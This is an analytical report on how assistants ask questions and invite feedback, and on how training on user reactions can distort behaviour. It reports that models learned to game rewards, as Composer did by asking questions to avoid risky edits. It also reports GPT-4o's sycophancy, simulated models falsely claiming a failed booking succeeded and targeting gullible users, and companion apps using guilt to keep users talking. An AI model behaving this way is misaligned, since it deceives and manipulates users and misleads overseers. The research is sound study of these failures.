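On October 29, 2026, OpenAI announced a rewritten Model Spec in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version organised the rules around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent, and replaced "the assistant" with "GPT". A new section, "Consider context carefully", covers what the model should take from memory and earlier conversations. This section is relevant to asking questions because an assistant has no reason to ask for a fact it already has.

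Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* and Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describe several of the new examples:

| What the user wants | What the model already has | What OpenAI wants it to do |
|---|---|---|
| A chocolate fondant | The user's earlier request to stop impulsive orders of sweets | Ask one simple question, then order if the user confirms |
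| Cupcakes for a child's class | The same earlier request | Order without asking |
| A marketing plan for the next three to five years | The names of the user's three restaurants | Use the names without asking which company it is for |
| A comparison of job offers | The user's stated wish for predictable hours | Use that priority, show that it has done so and let the user correct it |
| A refund of a $150 flight-change fee, by any means | The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers | Admit failure, without inventing a death, and ask whether the user will pay |

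The fondant question is a check-back, not a clarifying question. The order is clear, but two of the user's own wishes conflict, so the assistant needs to ask which one counts tonight. The cupcakes raise no such conflict because somebody else will eat them, and a question would only delay the order.

The restaurant and job examples involve facts and preferences from the past. Memory makes the model's guess more likely to be right, but memories can go out of date. A user who wanted predictable hours last year may no longer care about them, perhaps because the children are older. If the model states its assumption, the user can correct it with almost no effort. In the restaurant example, though, the user is less likely to notice an outdated name if it appears on page twelve of a thirty-page plan.

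Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that, under the new version, the model should cover every reading of an ambiguous request when possible and seek clarification as needed. It should also check with the user when they might not endorse the request on reflection, such as a request to send an angry email they could regret, or when they might want to take up a new opportunity.

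This widens the grounds for asking. The earlier rules dealt mainly with requests the model might misunderstand, while here the model understands the email but predicts that the user will regret sending it. As a safeguard, OpenAI says the model may raise such considerations but must not treat its prediction "as a decision the user has already made". If the user still wants to send the email, the model should help. But a model that overestimates people's regrets could follow this rule and still interrupt many clear requests. For example, it would question every blunt message from someone who regularly writes to colleagues that way and means it.

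Mowshowitz mainly objects to the examples. He argues that many of them have answers that several considerations all support, so neither the model nor the reader learns from them what to do in hard cases. The dessert pair seems open to this objection, since few people would want to be questioned about cupcakes for a school class. A more useful example might be an order for two dozen cupcakes with no reason given, where the model would have to decide whether the earlier request still applied.

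### Whether the examples could teach a habit

Some of the replies that OpenAI marked as compliant in October 2025 end with a question or an offer. The haiku reply asks whether the opinion was what the user was going for, and the Rochester reply offers to say more about any of the colleges. No rule in either case requires every reply to end that way, but the examples could still teach a model, or the people who write its training data, that a good reply does.

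OpenAI lends this some support by explaining that each example is meant to make one distinction clear "in a way that also demonstrates the desired style of response". A labeler who studies the examples before writing conversations is therefore right to copy their style, including the final question. The examples also don't simulate full conversations, so a reader sees that question after the first reply but never after the tenth, when it might have become tiresome.

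Pairing good and bad replies could add to the effect. In an invented pair, the compliant reply compares two dog breeds and ends with "Shall I go into more detail on either?", while the bad reply lectures the user about owning a dog and offers nothing further. OpenAI would intend this pair to teach the assistant not to lecture, but a labeler or a model grader could take the offer as part of what made the first reply good.

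There are good reasons to doubt that this matters much. OpenAI keeps the number of examples small and writes them mainly for human readers. It chooses prompts near difficult boundaries, where a final question is justified more often than after a simple request for a train time. In the JavaScript example, the reply with the question is the bad one, so the examples don't all favor asking. Training data contains far more conversations than the document does, and raters' preferences or text from older models could produce closing offers without it.

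The habit of closing with offers may also have a simpler explanation. A 2024 OpenAI document openly encouraged follow-up questions in chat, and parts of it came from material OpenAI had already used for RLHF. If labelers worked from similar advice, the model need not have picked up the habit by accident from the examples. OpenAI has confirmed neither explanation, so both remain conjecture.

An experiment could separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the examples. Two groups of writers would get the same rules and examples, but with the final questions and offers removed from one group's examples. The researchers would then fine-tune a copy of one model on each group's conversations and count how often each copy ended its replies to clear requests with a question or offer. A simpler version would give each document to a model grader and have it score pairs of answers that differ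 only in whether they end with an offer.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes scenarios that test how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec, with a small number for each statement in it. OpenAI reports that compliance has improved over time, and that a small part of the improvement comes from measuring older models against newer rules. Such scenarios can catch a model that guesses when it should ask. Reflexive asking is harder to catch because a single offer, such as one to write a packing list, breaks no rule. The problem appears only when someone counts offers over hundreds of ordinary replies.

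OpenAI also does not claim that its models follow the document fully. It usually writes rules for behaviour it expects its models to reach within about three months, so training may lag behind. Training can also teach something that conflicts with the rules, which OpenAI treats as a serious bug, or teach the right behaviour for the wrong reason. If every travel request in the training data lacked a starting city, a model might learn to ask about any travel request, even one that began "We live in Leeds". CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that current models do not yet fully reflect the October 2026 version either, and that OpenAI is exploring new training methods to help them learn its principles.

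### Rules, traits and retired advice on style

Mowshowitz says OpenAI mostly writes rules for what a model should do, while Anthropic puts more weight on Claude's character. Mowshowitz thinks the October 2026 version may have widened this difference. According to *SpecEval*, Anthropic trains for traits including "curiosity, open-mindedness, and thoughtfulness".

A trait could affect questions differently from a rule. Under OpenAI's guideline, the model should ask when it is appropriate, and a labeler can check a reply against that condition, but curiosity has no such condition. Most people enjoy a curious companion's questions on a long walk, even when the answers improve no result, but the same habit would be a nuisance in an assistant that is converting a spreadsheet. On the other hand, a model with good general judgement might handle requests that nobody thought to write a rule for. Whether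 training for curiosity makes Claude ask more questions, or better ones, is conjecture.

OpenAI had its own section on being curious, with the authority of a user-level rule. It removed that section in October 2026, though some of the material remains elsewhere, and described the change as part of retiring its detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz objects that curiosity is more than a matter of style and that OpenAI was wrong to play it down. If the section encouraged needless questions, later models may ask fewer of them, but a before-and-after comparison could not isolate the cause because so much else in the document changed at the same time.

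According to Infobae, OpenAI retired the advice on style because the form of a reply should suit the individual user, based on their feedback and context, and users differ in language, culture and habits. For closing offers, this means the model has to infer what each person wants instead of following one general standard. A user who types "stop offering me things" states the preference directly. Most people just ignore the offer and type their next request, so the model can't tell whether they found the offer harmless, found it irritating or never read it.

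## When users' reactions become the training signal

Once an assistant is in daily use, the developer can collect users' reactions at very little cost. A user-feedback signal is anything users do that a developer can use in training, from pressing a thumbs-up button to typing "no, we don't have a car". Users react only when they feel like it, whereas paid raters judge every reply in their queue. A single reaction can also have several causes. The table shows invented reactions to a plan for a family trip.

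| What the user does | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Whether the plan pleased the user at that moment | The reason, and whether the ferry times are right |
| Chooses between two plans | Which one the user liked more | Whether either is any good |
| Writes "We don't have a car" | What was wrong with the plan for this family | Whether the plan would suit a family with a car |
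| Says thanks | Satisfaction, or good manners | Whether the user checked anything |
| Keeps or undoes the work | Whether the result survived some use | Mistakes that nobody has noticed yet |
| Carries on the conversation | That the user still wants something | Whether the plan was worth building on or needed repair |
| Leaves | That the conversation is over | Whether the user was finished or gave up |

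Reactions are also rare. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot gave a heart to about 0.1% of its messages. The messages without a heart include excellent answers, wrong answers that nobody checked, and answers to people who never use hearts.

### How an invitation can raise ratings without improving answers

The assistant's wording affects whether users react and how. A reply that ends "Did this help? Please rate it" will probably collect more ratings than the same reply without that line. If the developer trains the next version on those ratings, that version's wording will affect the next batch of ratings. Over several rounds, wording that attracts favourable reactions can spread even if the answers stay the same.

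In a hypothetical example, an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 700 good and 300 bad. When users rate an answer, they rate good ones positively 90% of the time and bad ones 20% of the time. Only 2% of users rate anything, but inviting them to do so raises this to 10%.

| When the assistant invites a rating | Ratings of good answers | Ratings of bad answers | Positive ratings, on average | Positive share |
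|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 14 | 6 | 13.8 of 20 | 69% |
| Only after good answers | 70 | 6 | 64.2 of 76 | 84% |
| After every answer | 70 | 30 | 69 of 100 | 69% |
| Only after bad answers | 14 | 30 | 18.6 of 44 | 42% |

If the assistant asks for ratings only after good answers, its share of positive ratings rises from 69% to about 84%, even though its answers are no better. Asking after every answer keeps the share at 69% and gives the developer five times as many ratings. The extra ratings make the estimate more reliable, since chance would typically shift the share by about 10 percentage points with 20 ratings and by about 5 with 100.

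Training can reward this selective asking. Suppose a thumbs-up earns a reward of 1, a thumbs-down −1 and silence 0. Inviting feedback then raises the average reward for a good answer from 0.016 to 0.08, and lowers it for a bad answer from −0.012 to −0.06. Reinforcement learning would therefore favour invitations after good answers and discourage them after bad ones. The assistant could learn this pattern from a rough cue, such as whether the user has just said thanks, even if it couldn't judge quality reliably.

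A reward model trained on the selective ratings could also mistake an invitation for a sign of quality. In that data, 90% of rated answers with an invitation got a thumbs-up, compared with 20% of those without one, and an invitation is much easier to detect than a wrong ferry time. The assistant could then score higher by adding invitations to bad answers too. Fresh ratings would eventually expose this error, because users would still dislike the bad answers, but the incentive to ask selectively would remain.

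### Hearts, goodbyes and avoided edits

Han and colleagues' experiment at Meta shows how a harmless phrase can become a training target. They trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which ones would get a heart reaction, counting every message without one as a negative example. They then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B on a combination of this reward and rewards for helpfulness and safety, with the heart reward weighted at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

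The share of messages that received a heart, initially 0.1%, rose by 9.7% at the moderate weight and by 28% at the higher one, or about 10 and 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16%. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and 2.8%, and when one user typed gibberish, the most heavily trained version said goodbye repeatedly. Han and colleagues traced this to the training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. They attributed that to people often giving a heart as they finish a conversation.

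Both versions trained on hearts also ended replies with about half as many questions like "How can I help you further?" Training on user reactions therefore doesn't always produce more invitations. Users gave the hearts when a conversation was ending, and a question keeps it going. If a developer instead rewarded the model when users stayed in the conversation, it might ask more of these questions, though this is conjecture.

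Heart reactions did carry some information about satisfaction. New users whose rate of heart reactions was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, after the researchers controlled for how much people had used the chatbot. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised appropriate refusals.

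Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses a richer signal to train its coding model, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor collects users' responses and releases a retrained version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

At one point in training, Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from its edits, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Suppose, for illustration, that an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept earns −0.2 on average, while a question earns 0, so asking earns more even if the user's answer could not improve the edit.

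Jackson and colleagues want Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, but a quirk in the reward kept pushing it to ask more, and it would have edited code far less often if they had not intervened. They noticed the problem by monitoring Composer's editing rate, and they changed the reward. They don't report how many of the questions were needless.

Ordinary preference labels seem to discourage clarifying questions because a question contains no answer, but here asking a question was safe because it involved no edit. Feedback training can therefore lead to too few questions or too many, depending on how the developer scores a turn in which the assistant hasn't yet done the work.

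Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to cheat than a simulation, and that each attempt at cheating works like a bug report, provided the reward captures what users want. This argument is more convincing for code, which a programmer can run within the hour, than for advice whose faults take months to appear.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It told users what they wanted to hear, flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

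The update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an additional reward signal. OpenAI says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes that adding the ratings, together with other changes, including ones to memory, weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI thinks it likely amplified the shift toward sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and does not report how much each change contributed.

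OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it:

| Test | What it found |
|---|---|
| Evaluations on fixed sets of prompts | Results looked generally good, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release tracked sycophancy |
| A trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but nobody flagged sycophancy explicitly |

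OpenAI released the update despite the experts' unease because the signals from users were favourable, and later called this the wrong decision. The update had been trained partly on thumbs ratings, and OpenAI's user trials also rely on thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side choices and usage patterns. This overlap was a weakness in the trial, though it gets little attention in the account. If training makes a model better at winning approval, that will register as progress on a test that measures approval. In the constructed example, the rise from 69% to 84% would register as an improvement in the assistant.

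In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Someone who asks whether to quit their job may well give an encouraging reply a thumbs-up a minute after reading it. That rating stays positive even if, months later, they still haven't found another job and regret quitting.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before release. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that the company was refining its training techniques and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy. In its May account, OpenAI didn't say it would stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

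Nothing in these accounts suggests that GPT-4o asked users for ratings. The feedback loop can operate through the buttons even if the model never asks users to click them.

### Training on users who reward the wrong thing

A test based on average ratings is even less likely to reveal harm that affects only a few users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama 3 8B with KTO, a method that learns from single replies marked good or bad and doesn't need pairs. In each round, the model talked to the users, other language models rated the conversations, and the researchers retrained the model on the best- and worst-rated ones.

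| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the user, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | Claim success, discourage the trip or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice about trying something harmful | A pleasant experience soon after trying it | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
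| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even the most extreme views |

Outside the advice setting, the original model had rarely behaved this way, but the harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, showed it too.

In the booking setting, some of the model's evasions invited feedback. After a failed booking, it might ask, "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?", or ask for more details about the trip. The user couldn't see that the booking had failed, so these questions looked like a considerate check and a request for missing information. As with Composer's questions, they affected the reward by delaying a bad result.

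Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users exploitable. The model saw a short description of each user, which suggested whether the person was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, or made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, training produced a model that encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and behaved properly with the rest. This happened even when the descriptions didn't explicitly call users gullible.

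This is hard to catch in an average. If 2% of users switch from always disapproving to always approving, the overall positive share rises by just two percentage points, which would look to a developer like a small improvement.

The researchers tried two main remedies. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks, though, which could make a harmful model look safe. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training, using a general instruction, a written set of principles or a five-point scale. In another version, they trained the model against the rejected conversations.

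Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about success, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which was harder for the judge to recognise. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often barely detected the effects of the training. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the tests showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

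These results all come from simulations. Williams and colleagues chose settings in which they expected problems, and they call the advice setting unrealistic. The results show what training can produce when some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users do so. OpenAI's withdrawn update is evidence that training on real ratings can also go wrong, though OpenAI describes a general shift towards pleasing users, not the targeting of a few vulnerable users.

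### Learning from what users write next

Developers can learn much more from a user's later messages than from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million real conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.51% of messages, users tried again with some feedback or clarification, while only 1.25% expressed praise. After the fifth turn, such retries made up 83% of messages.

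Jin and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each unsatisfactory reply using the user's feedback, then applied DPO to make the rewrite more likely than the original. OpenAI's o3 picked the model's reply over ChatGPT's original one in 32.5% of cases before training and 52.0% after. Ten people who compared replies from the trained and untrained models chose the trained model's 72.6% of the time.

Much of that gain didn't depend on what users had said. When the researchers repeated the procedure with new replies written without the feedback, the model still reached 46.3%, so the users' words added 5.7 of the 19.5 points. Training on users' feedback also improved the score far more when a reward model removed poor rewrites and prompts, by 23.4 points compared with 2.5 without filtering.

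Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found more mixed results in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They collected WildChat replies that users had complained about or corrected, then used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to write new replies either with or without the user's feedback. They then fine-tuned two older models on the new replies. The table shows scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-turn questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users.

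| Training data | MT-Bench: Vicuna 7B | MT-Bench: Mistral 7B | WildBench: Vicuna 7B | WildBench: Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New replies after complaints, written without the feedback | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New replies after complaints, written with the feedback | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

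Using the feedback helped on the short questions but hurt on the hard ones, where Vicuna finished below its starting score. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model trained to infer unspoken wishes may follow them less closely. Mistral's large gains came mostly from imitating GPT-4o-mini.

The feedback itself also had problems. When GPT-4o-mini had to find feedback in whole conversations, it missed almost two thirds of it, and about four in ten of the messages it picked out were not feedback. Some users also praised a model for complying with requests it should have refused, so a developer who rewards responses that users praise could be training the model to comply with such requests.

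In a September 2026 reply, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argue that the fault lies partly in the evaluation. They inserted errors into good answers, for example by deleting a condition from a database command so that it would erase every user account. They then had models revise the answers with and without feedback. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the rates were 77.9% and 42.7%.

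On real conversations, Gemini resolved the user's complaint 70% of the time without feedback and 89% with it, while Qwen's rate rose from 26% to 53%. A stronger Gemini model then judged the revisions. When only the revision with feedback had resolved the complaint, the judge chose it 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. It tended to choose changes of style over corrections of substance.

The results on inserted errors are more reliable, because the researchers knew what was wrong. On real conversations, the automatic check for whether a revision resolved the complaint agreed only weakly with a human annotator (a kappa of 0.24). The comparison also favours revisions written with the feedback, since those written without it are judged on whether they resolve a complaint the writer never saw. The researchers also tested only the revisions and did not train a model on them. Still, if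 judges miss real corrections, the filters that Jin and colleagues found valuable may be discarding some of the most useful feedback.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* avoids a separate judge. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, compare how probable each token of a reply was when the model wrote it with how probable it becomes once the model has seen the user's next message:

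$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here x is the conversation so far, y_i the token, y_{<i} the tokens before it and o the user's next message. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for YES or NO and gets "YES, water is wet." The user replies, "I said YES or NO only." If adding this complaint to the model's context lowers the probability of "water" from 0.30 to 0.03 (illustrative numbers), A is −2.3, and training makes the extra words less likely.

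After training on 14,000 WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B improved on all five benchmark measures, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on one measure of general helpfulness but lost 1.2 on hard maths and coding prompts. Two versions of Olmo 3 improved only slightly. Most of these gains are small, but they suggest that users' later messages are useful even without ratings or a reward model.

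### Whether asking improves the signal

None of these studies compares training on requested feedback with training on volunteered feedback. The evidence suggests that asking users for feedback can improve the training signal if the developer decides when to ask and the question calls for a specific correction. Asking makes the signal easier to distort if the model being trained decides when to ask and its reward depends on the response.

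Specific feedback is more useful than a simple verdict. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested three levels of feedback on 400 of the answers with inserted errors. Qwen fixed 49% without feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what the problem was and 81% when told how to fix it. If an assistant plans a family's trip, its developer could therefore learn more from the parents' answer to "What would you change?" than from their answer to "Was this helpful?", provided they can judge the plan.

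A correction from one user may also be wrong for others. Of the real feedback that Don-Yehiya and colleagues examined, a model classified only 47.9% as feedback that should apply to everyone who made the same request. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan, the assistant should remember this for that user, but the developer shouldn't train the assistant to make every pasta recipe vegan.

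The developer can guard against selective asking by having the program choose at random which replies get an invitation. If invitations have already gone out unevenly, weighting can repair some of the damage. In the constructed example, the developer can count that 10% of users responded when invited and 2% when not. Dividing each group's ratings by its response rate gives

$$\frac{63/0.10 + 1.2/0.02}{70/0.10 + 6/0.02} = \frac{690}{1000} = 69\%$$

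which is the original share. The correction doesn't require knowing which answers were good. But it can't make the users who respond representative of those who stay silent, and if only delighted users bother to rate, both the weighted and the unweighted share will be too high.

Methods that learn from later messages could also discourage the assistant from asking clarifying questions. Suppose it asks a family where they are starting from, and a parent replies, "Leeds." Jin and colleagues count added clarification as a sign that the user is trying again, so their method could treat the question as a failed reply and train the model to give a plan immediately instead. The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues could have the same effect, because a model that has already seen the parent's answer has no reason to ask the question. Neither group reports how its training changed the rate of clarifying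 questions, so this is conjecture. A developer could prevent the problem by marking which user messages answer the assistant's questions and scoring each question by the plan that follows.

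## Closing offers and teasers as a habit

Evaluators can test whether an assistant asks out of habit by copying a set of complete requests, removing a necessary fact from each copy, and comparing how often the assistant's replies to each set invite feedback. In a made-up example, an assistant that invites feedback in 90% of its replies to complete requests and 92% of its replies to incomplete ones is asking out of habit, because the missing fact makes almost no difference. An assistant with rates of 5% and 60% is distinguishing between the two kinds of request.

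With 100 requests in each set, chance would typically shift the first difference by about 4 percentage points, so a 2-point gap is no evidence that the assistant distinguishes between the two sets. The 55-point gap is about ten times what chance would typically produce. The rates matter as well as the gap. An assistant that asks 3% of the time in both sets also fails to distinguish between them, but users would hardly notice its questions and would suffer more from its guesses.

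One combined count can hide good judgement about one kind of invitation and a habit in another. Suppose, in another constructed case, that the rates of 90% and 92% break down like this:

| Reply | Complete requests | Requests lacking a fact |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question, no answer yet | 4% | 58% |
| Full answer with a closing offer | 86% | 34% |
| Full answer with no invitation | 10% | 8% |
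| Any invitation | 90% | 92% |

This assistant times its clarifying questions well, but it makes closing offers out of habit. When it finishes an answer, it adds one about 90% of the time if the request was complete and 81% of the time if it wasn't.

Testing closing offers also requires a different pair of request sets, because an offer can be useful even after a request that included all the necessary details. One set should contain requests that often lead to another, and the other should contain requests that rarely do. Many people who ask for a trip plan will also need a packing list, while someone who asks for a train time usually needs nothing more. An assistant that makes an offer after 88% of trip plans and 85% of train times is doing so out of habit. Someone has to sort the requests into the two sets, and records of what users asked for next would help.

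Wu and colleagues' test of CollabLLM comes close to this comparison, but for clarifying questions. The model asked them more often on ambiguous requests than on clear ones, and training widened that gap from about 7 percentage points to 25. The studies below measure related behaviour, but none compares closing offers across two such sets of requests.

### How ChatGPT's endings changed

OpenAI's first *Model Spec* encouraged follow-up questions in chat in 2024. By early 2026, OpenAI's release notes were describing one adjustment after another to the way ChatGPT converses:

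| Date in 2026 | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| January 22 | GPT-5.2 Instant | A more conversational default personality, set through the system prompt |
| February 10 | GPT-5.2 Instant | A more measured tone, with the most important information placed first more reliably |
| March 3 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer "unnecessary dead ends", caveats and overly declarative phrases |
| March 5 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Less back and forth, and a plan shown at the start that the user can correct |
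| March 16 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Better follow-up tone and less teaser-style phrasing |
| May 28 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Easier reading, better pacing and fewer overly long replies |

The teaser fix came 13 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, a model that it said directly reflected user feedback on tone, relevance and conversational flow. OpenAI does not explain how the teasers arose. One conjecture is that the effort to remove dead ends may have contributed. The connection is weak if "dead ends" meant only refusals, but if training also favoured replies that gave the user a way to continue the conversation, the model could have learned to end with a teaser.

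OpenAI describes the March 16 update in one sentence and gives no figures for how common teasers were before or after it. It also doesn't say whether it retrained the model or changed the system prompt. The May entry for GPT-5.5 Instant doesn't mention endings, so it is unclear from the notes whether the improvement carried over to the newer model.

OpenAI took a different approach to getting user input with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which can show its plan while it works so that the user can correct it before the answer is finished. A parent who sees that a trip plan is about to start from London can change the starting point to Leeds before the model has written three days of train journeys. A user with no corrections can ignore the plan, and the model continues working.

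Users can change some of this behaviour themselves. ChatGPT's Personalization menu lets them choose a base style and tone and adjust characteristics such as warmth and emoji use. They can also write a standing instruction, such as "Stop when the answer is complete." The test for reflexive asking can measure the effect of such an instruction. In a hypothetical trial with 50 finished answers, it might cut closing offers from 45 to 10, as the user wanted. If it also cut clarifying questions about incomplete requests from 30 to 5, the instruction would be too broad, because the assistant would make more wrong guesses.

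An instruction that works now may stop working when the model is replaced, because the new model may have different habits or respond differently to the same instruction. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026 and the GPT-5.1 models on March 11, and it automatically moved existing GPT-5.1 conversations to newer models.

### What a benchmark counts as a hook

In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested language models for behaviour that encourages intimacy, dependence or prolonged use. They based the test on rules they developed with psychologists and with safety staff at AI companies. One rule prohibits engagement hooks, which they define as tactics that extend the conversation, encourage return visits or foster emotional dependency "beyond what users actually asked for".

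A language model judge checks for eight signs of a hook. The first is a cliffhanger, which includes deliberately withholding information the assistant could give at once, so a teaser counts. Others include making the user feel guilty for being away, promising to always be available, and urging the user to try something and report back. Invitations to return count if they "aren't tied to a concrete task".

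The eight signs don't include ordinary closing offers, such as an offer to add a packing list. A strict judge might still count that offer under the general definition, since the user didn't ask for a list. The hook rate is therefore a reasonable indicator of teasers and similar tactics, but it doesn't measure how often responses end with an offer.

The researchers started with real messages from WildChat and kept those that led at least one model to break a rule. They then had language models rewrite other real messages to make violations more likely. This produced 969 opening messages and 3,147 checks, each testing whether a reply to a particular message breaks a particular rule. About 510 of the checks concern hooks. According to the project's website, *Eudaimonia*, 228 of these come from unaltered user messages, where hooks make up 23.8% of all checks.

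Huang and colleagues published the messages in May 2026 with results for 22 models and added four newer models in September. The table gives overall violation rates across all nine rules for some of the 26 models. In the longer conversations, a model fails a check if any of its replies breaks the rule, which tends to raise the rates in the second column.

| Model | Opening messages | Longer conversations |
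|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.7 | 13.8% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% | 42.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.7% | 55.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.8% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.6% | 47.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.5% | 43.5% |
| Grok-4.3 | 37.6% | 44.2% |
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.9% | 68.5% |

When only hooks are counted, Grok-4.7 again had the lowest rate, and the highest rate was more than 50 percentage points above it. Claude Opus 4.6 used a hook in 36.3% of the relevant replies. Letting it reason for up to 10,000 tokens before replying lowered this only to 34.1%, so its use of hooks doesn't seem to come from too little reasoning.

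These rates are much higher than users would see in everyday use, because the researchers selected messages that had already drawn violations. They also chose casual conversation and filtered out programming, factual questions and editing. Closing offers are most likely to annoy users after those kinds of request, so a model could do well on this test and still add an offer every time it writes a spreadsheet formula.

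The AI judges' results also differ more on hooks than on most other rules. Claude Opus 4.6, the main judge, found hooks in 49.3% of the relevant replies, averaged over the models, while GPT-5.4 found them in 79.3% of the same replies. In a check of 20 replies, pairs of people agreed 95% of the time. Claude's judgements matched theirs 82.5% of the time and GPT-5.4's only 57.5%, little better than chance. People can apparently recognise a hook when given the definition, and Claude's figure of 49.3% is closer to their judgement.

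Verdicts also varied with small changes in the user's wording. Huang and colleagues paraphrased two messages for each rule, collected replies from six models and compared the verdicts with those for the original messages. For hooks, the verdict changed in 14 of 36 comparisons, the highest share for any rule. The models' replies are partly random, so some of these verdicts might have changed even with the same message. A single conversation is therefore poor evidence of a model's habits.

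The researchers also collected 229 longer conversations in which ChatGPT broke a rule in a later reply but not in its first. Of the 273 violations they first confirmed there, 126 were hooks, more than any other kind. After they checked three other models' replies for further violations, the share of hooks fell to 26.0%, close to the 23.8% for unaltered opening messages. The higher initial share may therefore be due more to ChatGPT, which wrote all the original replies, than to what happens later in conversations.

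### Messages that delay a goodbye

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues' *DarkBench* (2025) is an earlier test of manipulative patterns in chatbots, with 660 prompts in six categories. The "user retention" category covers attempts to build a false sense of friendship with the user, rather than closing offers. Llama 3 70B showed this pattern in 97% of its conversations in the category. The prompts are synthetic, whereas Huang and colleagues began with messages from real users.

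In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp examined 1,200 farewells on apps that offer an artificial friend or partner. A user who says goodbye is clearly not asking to continue, yet roughly four in ten farewells drew a manipulative reply, such as an appeal to guilt or a hint that the user was about to miss something. An invented example of such a hint is "Before you go, there's something I never told you."

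In experiments with about 3,300 American adults, replies that tried to keep people from leaving increased their engagement after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. Participants stayed out of curiosity or anger and did not enjoy the conversation more. The replies also made them feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app.

Companion apps are weak evidence about how often general assistants end their replies with offers or teasers. People use a companion app for the relationship, so no finished task marks the end of the conversation, and the developer may have designed the character to seem attached to the user. Someone who asks a general assistant for a train time hasn't said goodbye, and an offer to look up the return train doesn't use guilt to keep them talking.

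The experiments are more useful as evidence about people. Teasers rely on curiosity, which can make people send another message even if they get nothing out of it. A developer who counts that message as a sign of satisfaction will overestimate how much users like teasers.

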